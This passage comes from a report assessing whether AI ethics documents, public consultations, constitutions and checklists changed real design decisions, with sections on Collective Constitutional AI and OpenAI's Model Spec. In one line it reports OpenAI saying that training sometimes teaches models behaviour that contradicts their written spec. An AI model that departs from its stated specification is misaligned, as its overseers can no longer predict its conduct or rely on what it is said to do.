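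The review histories suggest why so many concerns led to no changes. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. After a rejection, the original reviewers had no further say, and reviewers at the next conference might not know about the flag. Only three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to be interviewed. One said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another compared the process to a coin flip, and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods essentially unchanged.

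Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check what happened. They also propose a review before researchers collect their data, which the Stanford grantee who had already finished collecting data would presumably have preferred. Like an ICLR reviewer, a caseworker who joins an AI project in its final month can offer useful criticism only after other people have built the system.

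Stanford's 25% and ICLR's 17% measure different things, so they do not show that early reviews work better than late ones. Stanford's figure comes from 16 people describing their own projects, most of whom had little work yet to change, while ICLR's comes from 446 finished papers whose authors had already failed once. There is a good argument for early review, since a plan is easier to change than a dataset, but no study has compared early and late review on similar projects.

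### How little of the evidence is experimental

Research on AI ethics in companies relies mostly on what people tell researchers. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. Researchers observed and questioned people in their normal work setting in three studies and ran controlled experiments in only two.

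Interviews are good for learning why a developer ignored a guideline or why a manager cancelled a fairness test, but much worse for showing what would have happened without the guideline. A developer who says that a company's principles influenced a product may be right, or may have made the choice for legal reasons and thought of the principles only afterwards.

The review contains signs that documents and rules matter. Several studies of American and British practitioners found that company policies and public debate first made them aware of AI ethics. Research in Australia found that the government's voluntary AI ethics principles had shaped practitioners' awareness. In Europe, practitioners often attributed their awareness to the General Data Protection Regulation, which is binding law. Practice also seems to have changed. Before 2023, many developers had never tested a system for unfair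 results, and those who did often improvised. Later studies describe established testing procedures, and some teams now look for possible bias while still defining the problem.

This is the best evidence that ethics documents have had some effect on industry, but it can't separate their effect from that of the new laws, public scandals, better software and specialised jobs that arrived over the same years. The earlier and later studies also mostly interviewed different people. One exception interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and found that they had come to see AI ethics as a more important issue in their field. Greater awareness does not necessarily change designs, however. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, studies found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

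Little of this evidence covers AI for social good. Deng and colleagues included only studies with industry participants, which ruled out studies of nonprofit staff alone. They also excluded studies of general software engineering, a category that would include the ACM experiments. A charity that wants to know whether a code would change its caseworkers' decisions has to extrapolate from studies of software companies, students and academic authors.

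A large funder could produce better evidence with little extra work. It could randomly assign half its new projects to an ethics review before data collection and the other half to a review just before launch. Someone who doesn't know which group each project was in would then compare the finished system with its original plan. With 160 projects, about as many as Stanford has reviewed, the trial could reliably detect a difference of roughly 20 percentage points between the groups. A third group could plan its work with frontline staff or affected communities, but the funder would need more projects to keep the same precision. Without such a comparison, funders can't tell whether a participatory programme that changes a decision in one project out of five does any better than a checkbox on a conference review form.

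## Ethics documents written by practitioners or with the public

People who run aid programmes have had their own ethics document, the Principles for Digital Development, since 2014. Its nine guidelines for using digital technology in international development grew out of problems that aid workers had seen for themselves. *Avoiding the Road to Nowhere*, a commentary on digital health, describes a time when small projects with similar functions overlapped in the same areas and often targeted the same health workers, a problem it calls "pilotitis". Aid agencies including UNICEF and USAID helped to write the principles, and 54 organisations endorsed them at the start.

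### How aid organisations revised their principles

By 2024 the number of endorsers had grown to 315. *A Retrospective on the First 10 Years of the Principles* (Mulobi and Sutton, 2025) describes how the Digital Impact Alliance, the nonprofit that looks after the text, organised a revision that year. The alliance first asked 60 people whether the principles needed revising, then held 15 meetings with 168 participants. A working group of 18 senior practitioners wrote a draft, received 61 public responses, and made the final edits. The alliance says over 300 people and organisations took part. The four figures add up to 307, so that total is correct only if almost nobody took part twice.

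Practitioners therefore did the drafting, which had been the hardest step for outsiders to join in Brussels. They had less freedom to set the scope. Digital Impact Alliance's *Principles for Digital Development* (2025) reports that the first 60 people asked wanted to "refresh rather than overhaul" the text and keep the intent of all nine principles. Priya Vora, the alliance's chief executive, said in BMZ Digital.Global's *Tinkering, testing, constructing further* that all of the more than 300 organisations behind the principles had agreed that a revision was needed, but the alliance's own list of steps mentions only the 60 people answering that question.

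The table pairs the original principles, as *Avoiding the Road to Nowhere* lists them, with their closest equivalents in the new text.

| Original | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Understand the existing ecosystem | Understand the existing ecosystem |
| Design with the user | Design with people |
| Design for scale; build for sustainability | Build for sustainability |
| Be data driven | Use evidence to improve outcomes |
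| Use open standards, data, source and innovation | Create open and transparent practices |
| Reuse and improve; be collaborative | Share, reuse, and improve |
| Address privacy and security | Establish people-first data practices |
| No equivalent | Design for inclusion |
| No equivalent | Anticipate and mitigate digital harms |

The change from "user" to "people" matters most for affected communities. The new principle covers anyone who will use a system or be affected by it, and calls for them to lead the design or participate meaningfully in it. It now clearly includes a family that is ranked by a risk score but never sees the software. The principle on harms is the only one that singles out AI, which it describes as a technology whose effects are less well known.

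Much of the advice concerns matters that general AI ethics documents rarely cover. Teams should state the long-term costs of a system, including licences, maintenance and training, and who will pay them. They should plan to transfer or delete the data safely when a project ends, and avoid "innovation for the sake of innovation". In the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, sustainability mostly meant the environment. In this advice, it also means having the money to keep the system running. Few of the funders in Lin and colleagues' collection provided for that.

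The principles are still broad, and each endorser decides how to apply them. *Avoiding the Road to Nowhere* was written to provide a clearer path to action, with examples and more specific guidance than the principles. A charity choosing between two thresholds would find good advice on whom to ask, but not on how many households it is acceptable to miss.

During the comment period, which ran until 20 February 2024, the development technology site ICTworks republished the call for feedback as *Please Help Update the Digital Principles for the Next Decade* (2024). A reader, Mike Dawson, commented that the problem was a lack of implementation, not the principles themselves. He wanted indicators, such as the percentage of digital products available under an open licence. The final text has no such indicators. The alliance's account of the consultation doesn't specify which comments changed which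 sentences, so the influence of the 61 responses is unknown.

### Evidence beyond endorsements

Mulobi and Sutton, who both work for the alliance, surveyed 34 organisations in 18 countries. 59% had formally endorsed the principles, and about half (roughly 17) showed "tangible operational changes". These organisations had volunteered for the survey and were already more active than most. 64% gave a neutral rating to the practical application of the principles. The data covers 2021 to 2024, so nearly all of it concerns the original text, not the revision.

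The interviews show three ways the principles might reach a project. GIZ, the German development agency, wrote internal guidance on how each principle applies to its work. Fingo, an umbrella body for about 260 Finnish NGOs, requires funding applicants to show how they will follow the principles. IntelliSoft, a Kenyan company that builds digital health systems, advised the health ministry on what became the Digital Health Act 2023. Its chief executive said the principles had influenced the language of the law, which includes user-centred design, data protection and data exchange between systems.

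Fingo's rule is probably the strongest of these because, as with Stanford's ethics review, an applicant who ignores it may lose funding. But an applicant can also describe an existing plan in the right vocabulary, and Mulobi and Sutton acknowledge that superficial compliance is a problem. IntelliSoft's account is plausible, but Kenya had already passed a general data protection law in 2019, which is another likely source for at least the data protection part of the health act. The three cases show that practitioners' text can get into funding rules and perhaps legislation, unlike most company principles, but none documents a feature, dataset or threshold that a team changed because of a principle.

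### Checklists and community rules

DrivenData, which runs data science competitions for social causes, made Deon, a tool that adds an ethics checklist to the files of a data science project. The items include whether the team has a plan for responding if the results harm users, and whether it can turn the model off or return to an earlier version. DrivenData also collected real examples of what had gone wrong for the items on the list. Including them is promising because, in McNamara and colleagues' experiment, students who remembered the Volkswagen scandal were less willing to write test-evading software.

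A checklist of this kind is much closer to a design decision than a principle is. A developer who has to answer a question about an off switch may notice that the system lacks one, whereas "Be accountable" doesn't oblige anyone to build one. The checklist's influence could also be easier to study. If a team keeps the checklist with its code, a researcher can look for changes to the system around the time someone ticked an item, since the tick alone would show very little.

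Data for Democracy, a volunteer network of data scientists and technologists, chose a more familiar format, the pledge. It developed data ethics principles with Bloomberg and the data company BrightHive, and invited individuals to sign them. A pledge suits volunteers who move between projects because it is tied to the person rather than to an employer. But signatories, like many of the engineers in Ruster's review, may lack the power to act on a concern.

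A smaller document, *AI for Good Community Principles*, comes from people who make AI for social good. Piterova published it as a first draft and invited objections. Some of its ten principles, such as transparency and accountability, are standard, but others would be unusual in a company's code. For example, projects should commit to staying as long as necessary, because the people they help are not "dependents" to abandon when the funding stops. Teams should also protect the mental health of anyone who labels data about domestic abuse or suicide attempts. A further list of "big no-no's" bans gimmicks, on the grounds that pointless technology draws attention and money away from the problem.

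The same list includes "No reports", because the community's members prefer building things to writing about them. This preference helps explain why outsiders can't tell whether the principles changed what the members built.

### Montréal and UNESCO

The Montréal Declaration grew from seven values to ten principles during public consultation. The draft that its organisers presented in November 2017 listed well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. They then held workshops with citizens, experts and other interested groups. The final version, from December 2018, added headings for solidarity, prudence, diversity and sustainable development, and no longer had a separate one for knowledge.

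These changes are larger than those made to the Principles for Digital Development. They came after the workshops, but citizens may not have asked for them, since experts also took part and had their own views on what was missing. Sustainability and solidarity were both uncommon in the documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, so the organisers did not simply add the most popular principles of the time.

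In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) describe the declaration and several other frameworks as "largely aspirational", and argue that these place responsibility with experts and organisations instead of the public affected. Several of these researchers work at the Université de Montréal, which published the declaration. Their criticism could hold even if the drafting process was open, because citizens can help write a principle and still have no role when a developer applies it. Participants in the team's own workshops wanted decision-making power to move closer to the communities that live with a system, but there were only 20 participants, and 15 were researchers or industry practitioners.

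A group of 24 experts prepared the first draft of UNESCO's *Recommendation* in 2020, and UNESCO invited public comments on it. Member states then negotiated the text and adopted it in 2021. Comparing the first and final versions shows which sentences changed, but not whether a citizen, an expert or a diplomat was responsible. The *Recommendation* is also addressed mainly to states, so if it affects a charity's AI model, it will probably do so indirectly, through a national policy or law.

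### Partnership on AI's guide to participation

Park's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, published in 2025 by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, advises companies on how to involve the public. It lists the 18 members of the task force that drafted it. Six worked for companies (two at IBM and one each at Google, Apple, Intel and eBay) and three for universities or university research centres. The other nine came from research institutes, advocacy groups and similar organisations. At least one was clearly an AI for social good practitioner, the chief technology officer of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds language technology.

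The partnership chose people with long experience of public participation in business settings, and left out members of newly formed corporate teams. It paid honoraria to those who qualified, unlike the European Commission, which covered only travel. Most of the 18 people chosen identified as members of marginalised groups, but the partnership acknowledged that all of them worked professionally on AI or digital technology and earned more than a living wage, unlike many of the people companies would consult.

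Comments came from an online form, an academic workshop and sessions at Google Research. The drafting account lists many commenters by name in its acknowledgments but does not attribute any change to them. The structure changed at least in part. The public draft, Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for Participatory and Inclusive AI*, had chapters on six situations, such as collecting data from users or testing a product for risks, and ended with a discussion of AI tools that could stand in for participants. The final guide for newcomers, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, starts instead with reasons to involve the public and a map of everyone concerned.

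That map is unusually explicit about who holds power. The company or team that sponsors an exercise can end it at any time and keeps control of what it collects. Participants can refuse to take part, but may have "little to no control" over how the sponsor interprets or uses their answers. The guide lists profit, good publicity and better products among the benefits for companies.

On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, because a product team could follow the guide conscientiously, learn that a feature endangers disabled users and release it anyway. The guide may still make that outcome less likely by helping staff argue for earlier conversations with the right people. It came out only in 2025, so it would be unfair to expect much documented influence yet.

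### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

The documents described so far can affect an AI system only if they persuade people to act on them. AI companies have also begun to use written principles in training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the principles are instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model uses them to choose between possible responses, and its choices help train the final model. This makes the effect of a text much easier to measure, because researchers can change the principles, repeat the training and compare the results.

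In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) gathered principles for a chatbot's behavior from the public. The team, from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. It excluded people who had never heard of generative AI because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after casting at least 30 votes.

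They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements. Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the probability of agreement in one group by the probability in the other:

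score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The team set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and narrowly miss the cut-off. A statement supported by 90% of a group of 600 but only 40% of a group of 400 would score just 0.36, even though 70% of people overall support it.

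*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection, since the larger group can't impose a principle that the smaller one rejects. But it gives less protection to minorities that don't form a voting group of their own. If 30 wheelchair users voted the same way on one statement but otherwise voted like everyone else, the software would spread them across the two groups, and their shared view would barely affect the result.

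The public constitution included a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which had no specific equivalent in Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity, and more of its principles encouraged good behaviour rather than discouraging bad behaviour.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The reduction was comparatively large for disability. The two models scored almost the same on language (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

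Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the models. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which under the usual formula means raters would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant. Its direction is also slightly uncertain, because the measure is called harmlessness in the paper's text and harmfulness in its table.

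Some differences in the models' behaviour matched their constitutions. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. The public model more often declined to give political opinions, which also fits its constitution's emphasis on impartiality.

This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than interviews with developers, though it comes from one training run per text. The tests also did not measure whether the models followed individual principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. Participants did not decide what should happen when two principles conflict, and the researchers left that to the model.

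Both were research models, but one result reached a product. According to the Claude 3 model card, released in March 2024, Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to Claude's constitution. This meets the test of outside input changing a design decision, although Anthropic chose which public principle to adopt.

The researchers did not choose the 1,002 participants for being AI for social good practitioners. A nurse or food bank analyst may have been among them, but would have been voting as a citizen on how a general chatbot should behave. Such a vote can show that people value accessibility, but not that a particular risk score loses track of families who move house. The method could work with other groups, such as an aid agency's field staff, since Huang and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses it define the relevant public explicitly.

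Anthropic has since changed its approach. Its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a text that explains the company's reasons at length, and the text itself, *Claude's Constitution*, credits "many people at Anthropic and beyond" as well as several Claude models. The company has also heard from far more people. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews in which an AI asked users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Those answers may influence later versions, but interviews give people less control over the text than the earlier vote did.

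### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Lawfare compares it to case law, because it pairs principles with sample requests and examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to revise the Model Spec with public input from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

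Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed between five and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate their agreement with the document, since OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the text. Disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

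Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces an amendment on political content that OpenAI adopted. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and makes clear that this applies to any topic, politician or party.

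LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes two requests that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many also wanted to allow erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI already favoured in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards.

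In these three cases, OpenAI made the clarification the public wanted but not the two more substantial changes. Its argument was reasonable, since people who judge one response at a time have little reason to consider the effects of a model producing ten million of them. But participants could not contest that argument, and the researchers did not ask them whether the final amendments reflected what they had meant. A practitioner who had dealt with election disinformation might have helped both OpenAI and the participants.

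The effect of public input on OpenAI's models is less clear than its effect on the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the document and sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts it. Alongside that explanation, OpenAI released tests that measure how well its models comply. Running similar tests before and after an amendment could show whether public input had changed the models' answers, though OpenAI would also need to rule out the effects of other changes in training.

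In a follow-up study, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria that the original participants had written or rated for 986 requests. In a new test with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, people preferred the response that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The criteria therefore capture some of people's preferences but miss a great deal.

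Combining the criteria also hid some disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for Islamic context and another for no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The condensed list keeps four compatible criteria and omits both of these. A health worker from the region might have known which answer would be more useful there, but the study recruited people for their range of views, not for that kind of experience.

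## Methods that let development teams work out ethics themselves

The people building a system still have to decide what a principle means for their data, deadline and client, no matter who wrote it. Some researchers have therefore started with the development team. In Singapore, Findlay and Seah brought practitioners together to talk about ethics at work. A group based mainly at Microsoft designed a fairness checklist with the kind of people who would use it. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, publishes the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions for teams to discuss. Participants in all three efforts mostly welcomed the chance to talk, but only users of the Canvas described projects that stopped as a result.

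### "Shared fairness" conversations in Singapore

Findlay and Seah call their approach "shared fairness". Everyone who takes part in a decision about an AI system, such as which data to use, should share responsibility for making that decision fair, so a designer couldn't assume that fairness was the compliance officer's job. Responsibility is limited to the people involved in each decision. Findlay and Seah compare this approach to the spirit of a *kampong*, a Malay village where people share the benefits of what they do.

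They chose fairness because they think people can recognise it in context without first agreeing on a definition. That is optimistic, given the charity's two thresholds. Discussing fairness at the charity would have helped mainly by showing people that they meant different things by it.

The pilot ran from November 2019 to April 2020, and some of the later sessions moved online because of the pandemic. Each conversation had three stages:

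1. Participants described their own work with AI and data, which also helped them to trust the group.
2. They compared their own idea of ethics with what their employers taught and with published principles, and discussed which principles mattered in their work.
3. They discussed whether they felt responsible for ethical design, worked through hypothetical cases, and considered what wording would make ethics useful in their jobs.

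*Conversations on Ethical AI* (Findlay and Seah, 2020) describes one workshop, held on 2 March 2020 with four practitioners. One was a software engineer at an online marketplace, another automated routine work for organisations, and a third had a background in marketing and data management. The fourth had worked in banks and advised on the Monetary Authority of Singapore's AI principles, so at least one participant had already contributed to an ethics document.

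The group looked at a ranked list of principles whose top three matched those in Jobin and colleagues' review. One participant doubted that anything below the top three was useful, and said sustainability was "not an AI question". Some of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed would have disagreed. A group of only commercial developers could easily discard a principle that a conservation charity needs.

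In one hypothetical case, a law enforcement client supplied biased data and refused to identify the biases in its past decisions. Participants suggested removing the biases or building the system from more abstract data. One also asked what problem the client wanted to solve, which raises the question of whether to build the system at all. In a case about leaking health records, one participant proposed separating the private data, but wondered whether people would accept that "on a tight timeline".

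Findlay and Seah wanted these discussions to create a "third space" in which developers could connect their working language with the language of published principles. Sometimes participants simply translated terms, regularly reducing non-maleficence to "harm". One participant went further, observing that transparency mattered between a developer and its client, while justice concerned the client's effect on the public. Distinguishing the two in this way assigns duties to particular people, which many guidelines fail to do. In the project on environmental complaints, the students would have had to explain the model's limits to the government agency, and the agency would have had to treat complainants fairly.

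The method draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that norms emerge when people reason together, hear opposing views and reach agreement without coercion. Findlay and Seah used this ideal to judge how companies adopt principles. Some companies say they have tested their principles on staff, but Findlay and Seah thought this looked more like validation than a debate about what the principles should be. Findlay and Seah's own workshops could not fully meet the ideal either, because even a single project team has leaders and followers, but they found that participants became more candid as a conversation went on.

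### What participants said about their work

Deadlines came up repeatedly. One participant said that on a contract for another company, meeting its terms drove most choices and "there is little room for thinking about ethics". An appendix to Findlay and Seah's longer account describes a participant who objected when colleagues broke a protocol for transferring data. Despite the objection, everyone carried on, including the people who had written the protocol, because they could find no other feasible way to make the transfer and fulfil the contract. The participant said no personal data was leaked.

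Some participants were also confused about who was responsible for ethics. One felt that ethics was not pressing during model building because that stage was so far removed from the model's effects on the outside world. Others struggled with the vocabulary. One was unsure what dignity and solidarity meant, and wondered whether privacy already covered dignity. In the March workshop, nobody mentioned the well-publicized fairness toolkits from IBM and Google, even when the group was discussing how to correct biased data.

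Some participants raised issues that their employers were unlikely to let them decide. One asked whether it was ethical to work on stock portfolios when medical problems needed attention. Another said researchers would not be working on their current topics if they could choose their own. Charity staff have usually settled what to work on, but they face other questions that these groups had little reason to discuss, such as how to stay neutral in a war.

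The pilot's participants came from a technology multinational, private consultancies and state-backed developers, and no charity appears among them. Findlay and Seah presented the work at a conference called Artificial Intelligence for Good, according to *AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia*, a page from their research centre, CAIDG, but the pilot mostly concerned commercial and government work. They noticed that large companies could afford ethics staff and training, while smaller ones dealt with ethics sporadically, often in a crisis. Most charities presumably resemble the smaller companies.

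Findlay and Seah had promised confidentiality, so they did not disclose how many people or organisations took part in the pilot as a whole. They also did not try to recruit a representative group and, most importantly, did not measure whether anyone changed a design afterwards. The pilot is decent evidence that some developers lack time, authority and usable language for ethics, but not that talking about these problems changes what developers build.

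### A checklist designed with 48 practitioners

A checklist can stay in a team's routine after a conversation ends, but checklists have a mixed record. Airline pilots skipped or bundled items that seemed redundant, and misuse of checklists contributed to several crashes in the 1980s. Surgeons at first refused to use theirs. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) suspected that AI ethics checklists would fail in similar ways if practitioners had no part in designing them.

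They recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects in fields such as healthcare, education and advertising. The largest groups were product managers and data scientists or machine learning engineers. The work went through several rounds:

1. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners about how they handled fairness and what they wanted from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a first version from existing checklists and research. It covered six stages, from imagining a system to monitoring it after launch, with six to 14 items in each.
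2. In eight workshops, 19 practitioners used sticky notes to suggest changes and coloured dots to mark items that would be easy or difficult. The researchers then revised the checklist.
3. In 19 more workshops, 21 practitioners commented on the new version. They also responded to storyboards of good and bad ways a company might use it, and drew their own. The researchers then revised the checklist again.

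Practitioners edited a draft that already contained the six stages, which they supported because they wanted a checklist that fit their existing work. They also helped identify moments when a team already stops and could discuss fairness without adding another meeting. These moments are called "pause points", a term from medicine.

Some practitioners worried that managers would game any numerical target. The checklist has no such targets, and teams define their own fairness criteria. This makes superficial compliance a little harder, but it also leaves the hardest choice, how to define fairness, to the team.

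Most practitioners thought it would be difficult to consult the people a system might affect, because they lacked resources or suitable methods. The researchers nevertheless added checklist items on consultation at every stage, hoping to encourage organisations to change. They also included items on monitoring fairness after launch, which several practitioners expected to find hard. A checklist limited to what developers found convenient might have involved affected communities much less.

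Many practitioners hoped that a formal process would protect people who raise concerns. Their companies mostly dealt with fairness when someone happened to notice a problem. One participant described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set point for raising concerns. Another wanted everyone to have a "big red button" that would stop a release without marking the person who pressed it as a troublemaker. Medicine offers some precedent for this. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

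### What happened to the checklist later

Madaio and colleagues planned to test the checklist with teams. In the later study *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues instead interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each and asked them to adapt the checklist to their own projects. Only three had used it before, so much of the evidence is about how people imagined they would use it.

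The published *AI Fairness Checklist* is explicitly a starting point for teams to customise, and customising it took substantial work. Teams had to add rules for their own field, such as protections for medical records, and turn broad questions into tasks. One policy adviser loved an item about who would gain or lose power from a system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" Most participants thought project or product managers should adapt the checklist, though one complained that in practice no one was clearly responsible for it.

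The checklist does cover whether to build a system or keep it running. If a team finds a harm during testing that it can't fix, it should document why and consider abandoning development. After launch, the team may need to roll back or shut down a system that fails its fairness criteria. But someone needs the authority to act on these items. A product manager who had used the checklist, and who worked on health research with nonprofit partners, asked who could make the final "Go" or "No-go" decision. The manager also wanted a trained adviser to review completed checklists and challenge the team.

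One account comes close to documenting an influence on design. A manager at a health data consultancy said that discussing ethics early gave the team a shorthand for later arguments, such as whether a model should include race or gender. In one case the team needed to include them to measure unequal effects, and could refer back to its earlier discussion. However, this manager had used the Deon checklist instead, and the team might have made the same choice without it.

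Customising the checklist may be useful in itself. Several participants thought it would help colleagues notice possible harms and agree on what fairness meant for their project. Findlay and Seah had similar aims for their conversations. But commercial priorities can limit what teams do with that awareness. In related research on fairness testing, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) found that business pressures led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. None of the three studies compared systems built with the checklist to systems built without it.

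### The Data Ethics Canvas

The Open Data Institute first published its Data Ethics Canvas in 2017 and last updated it in June 2021. The one-page canvas has 15 bubbles in four colour-coded sections. Each bubble contains a few questions on topics such as where data comes from, whom a project affects and how to reduce harm. People downloaded the canvas 3,525 times in 2024, and its users have included Barclays, the Co-op and the nonprofit Global Fishing Watch.

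*Brokering Ethics*, by Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, reports interviews with 22 users of the Canvas between January and April 2025. Most ran it as a group exercise, often a workshop, because colleagues noticed different problems and needed to agree on what to do. One participant stressed that it was important to invite "the quiet people on the front line". Another recalled that technical staff with no interest in ethics began to think about it when analysing and presenting data.

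Some participants described how the Canvas affected their projects. The table shows how many participants the study cites for each effect, and some are counted in more than one row.

| Reported effect | Participants cited |
|---|---|
| Showed that a project was too risky to go ahead | 2 |
| Showed that a team could reduce its concerns and go ahead | 5 |
| Led a consultant to make recommendations | 3 |
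| Produced a list of challenges that the team referred to later | 2 |
| Produced an assessment for senior decision-makers | 1 |
| Added items to a risk register | 1 |

The clearest evidence that any of these methods changed a decision comes from the two participants who said projects had been stopped. But Worth and colleagues did not ask for details of specific projects, because organisations are often reluctant to share them, so readers cannot check what the projects were, how close they were to starting or whether they would have been stopped anyway.

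The projects that went ahead are harder to interpret. The Canvas may have changed two decisions, probably for the better, by helping a nervous team find a way to protect people's data in a useful project it would otherwise have abandoned. But the team might have gone ahead regardless, in which case the exercise may only have made everyone more comfortable. The five participants' accounts don't show which happened.

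In the remaining rows, the Canvas produced advice or documents. These can change a system only if someone acts on them, as when a senior manager reads an assessment and cancels a feature, and workshop leaders often didn't know whether anyone had. Some participants thought sessions of one to three hours were too short to work out the next steps, and one said the Canvas identified a potential harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". Nobody described a formal evaluation of what the Canvas had changed.

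Two organisations tried to supply that link. One adapted the Canvas and added a workshop in which product managers could check how well people had thought through the issues. At the other, a participant used the Canvas to persuade senior staff that ethics deserved a formal place in their work. The organisation then required a range of ethics activities and set strict rules for acting on any concerns that emerged. One of the two participants who reported that a project had been stopped came from this organisation. This fits the evidence from Stanford's ethics review, where researchers had to respond to concerns before receiving funding.

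A participant who had helped other organisations use the Canvas said that public bodies and nonprofits were usually more engaged than companies, but less likely to make it part of their routine. This is one person's impression, though it is plausible for organisations that care a lot about ethics but have few staff to follow it up.

The sample probably makes the Canvas look more effective than it is. Most participants were champions of the tool in middle or senior roles, and seven worked for the Open Data Institute, where two of the three researchers also worked part-time. People who had attended a workshop and ignored it were unlikely to volunteer for the study. Nearly all the sessions that participants described also involved only people from inside the organisation, so even a decision to stop a project usually reflected what staff thought would be bad for others.

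The Canvas also predates much of the current use of AI. Several participants were unsure whether it covered their concerns about AI systems, and one noted that it had nothing on the environment. A team could add its own questions, but this again requires someone with the time and knowledge.

### Responsibility without power

These methods can give junior staff more responsibility without giving them more power. The participant in Singapore noticed and reported the problem with the data transfer, but colleagues overruled the objection. If the employer had first held a conversation about shared responsibility, colleagues might still have overruled the objection, and the employee would now share the blame. The company could also cite the conversation as proof that it took ethics seriously.

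Junior staff may have good reason to stay silent. One designer in Madaio and colleagues' study had heard senior employees tell a room of junior designers to act ethically and not worry about their careers, and remarked that this was easy for a senior person to say. Users of the Canvas likewise said that good results often depended on one committed person who adapted the questions, brought colleagues together and followed up with them afterwards.

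Findlay and Seah accept much of this objection. They write that rank-and-file workers have limited control over what they develop, and that power differences in most companies make it hard for these workers to take responsibility. They argue that top and middle managers must therefore commit first. Because managers may not want to give up power, Findlay and Seah suggest offering them something in return, such as a reputation that attracts talented recruits. Managers must also decide early whether to attend, since attending lets them hear directly from junior staff but may make those staff say less.

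Findlay and Seah suggest that a team could share the duty to raise an alarm, so that nobody has to do it alone. This could protect team members, because a group is harder to dismiss as troublemakers than one person. However, the team still couldn't stop a launch without the authority to do so.

How well the reply works depends on what managers commit to. Findlay and Seah found that getting workshops approved took a lot of time, and one organisation agreed because the sessions might improve its training, which committed it only to hosting a discussion. To answer the objection, managers would have to commit to what happens afterwards, such as who must respond to a concern, by when, and whether the concern can delay a release. Some technology companies have already done this for accessibility. A participant in the checklist study recalled that teams once released products despite accessibility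 problems, but now "definitely block shipping" until they fix them.

In a social good project, the manager may not have enough power either. If a charity buys a finished model from a supplier, its director can promise to listen to caseworkers but not to change the threshold. Some of the Singapore participants faced the same difficulty as suppliers, because their clients' contracts determined so much of their work. In notes on those discussions, Findlay and Seah suggested that clients and designers should have to follow the same ethical standards, and called ethics in AI contracts "a key issue". The charity's contract, for example, could let it suspend the model without penalty when caseworkers find that it is missing families who have moved house.

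## Projects designed or governed with the communities they serve

A contract that lets a charity suspend a model is useful only if the model is deployed. Lin and colleagues asked community organisations about 14 partnerships, of which only two had reached deployment, though some projects were still under way.

### What partners say goes wrong

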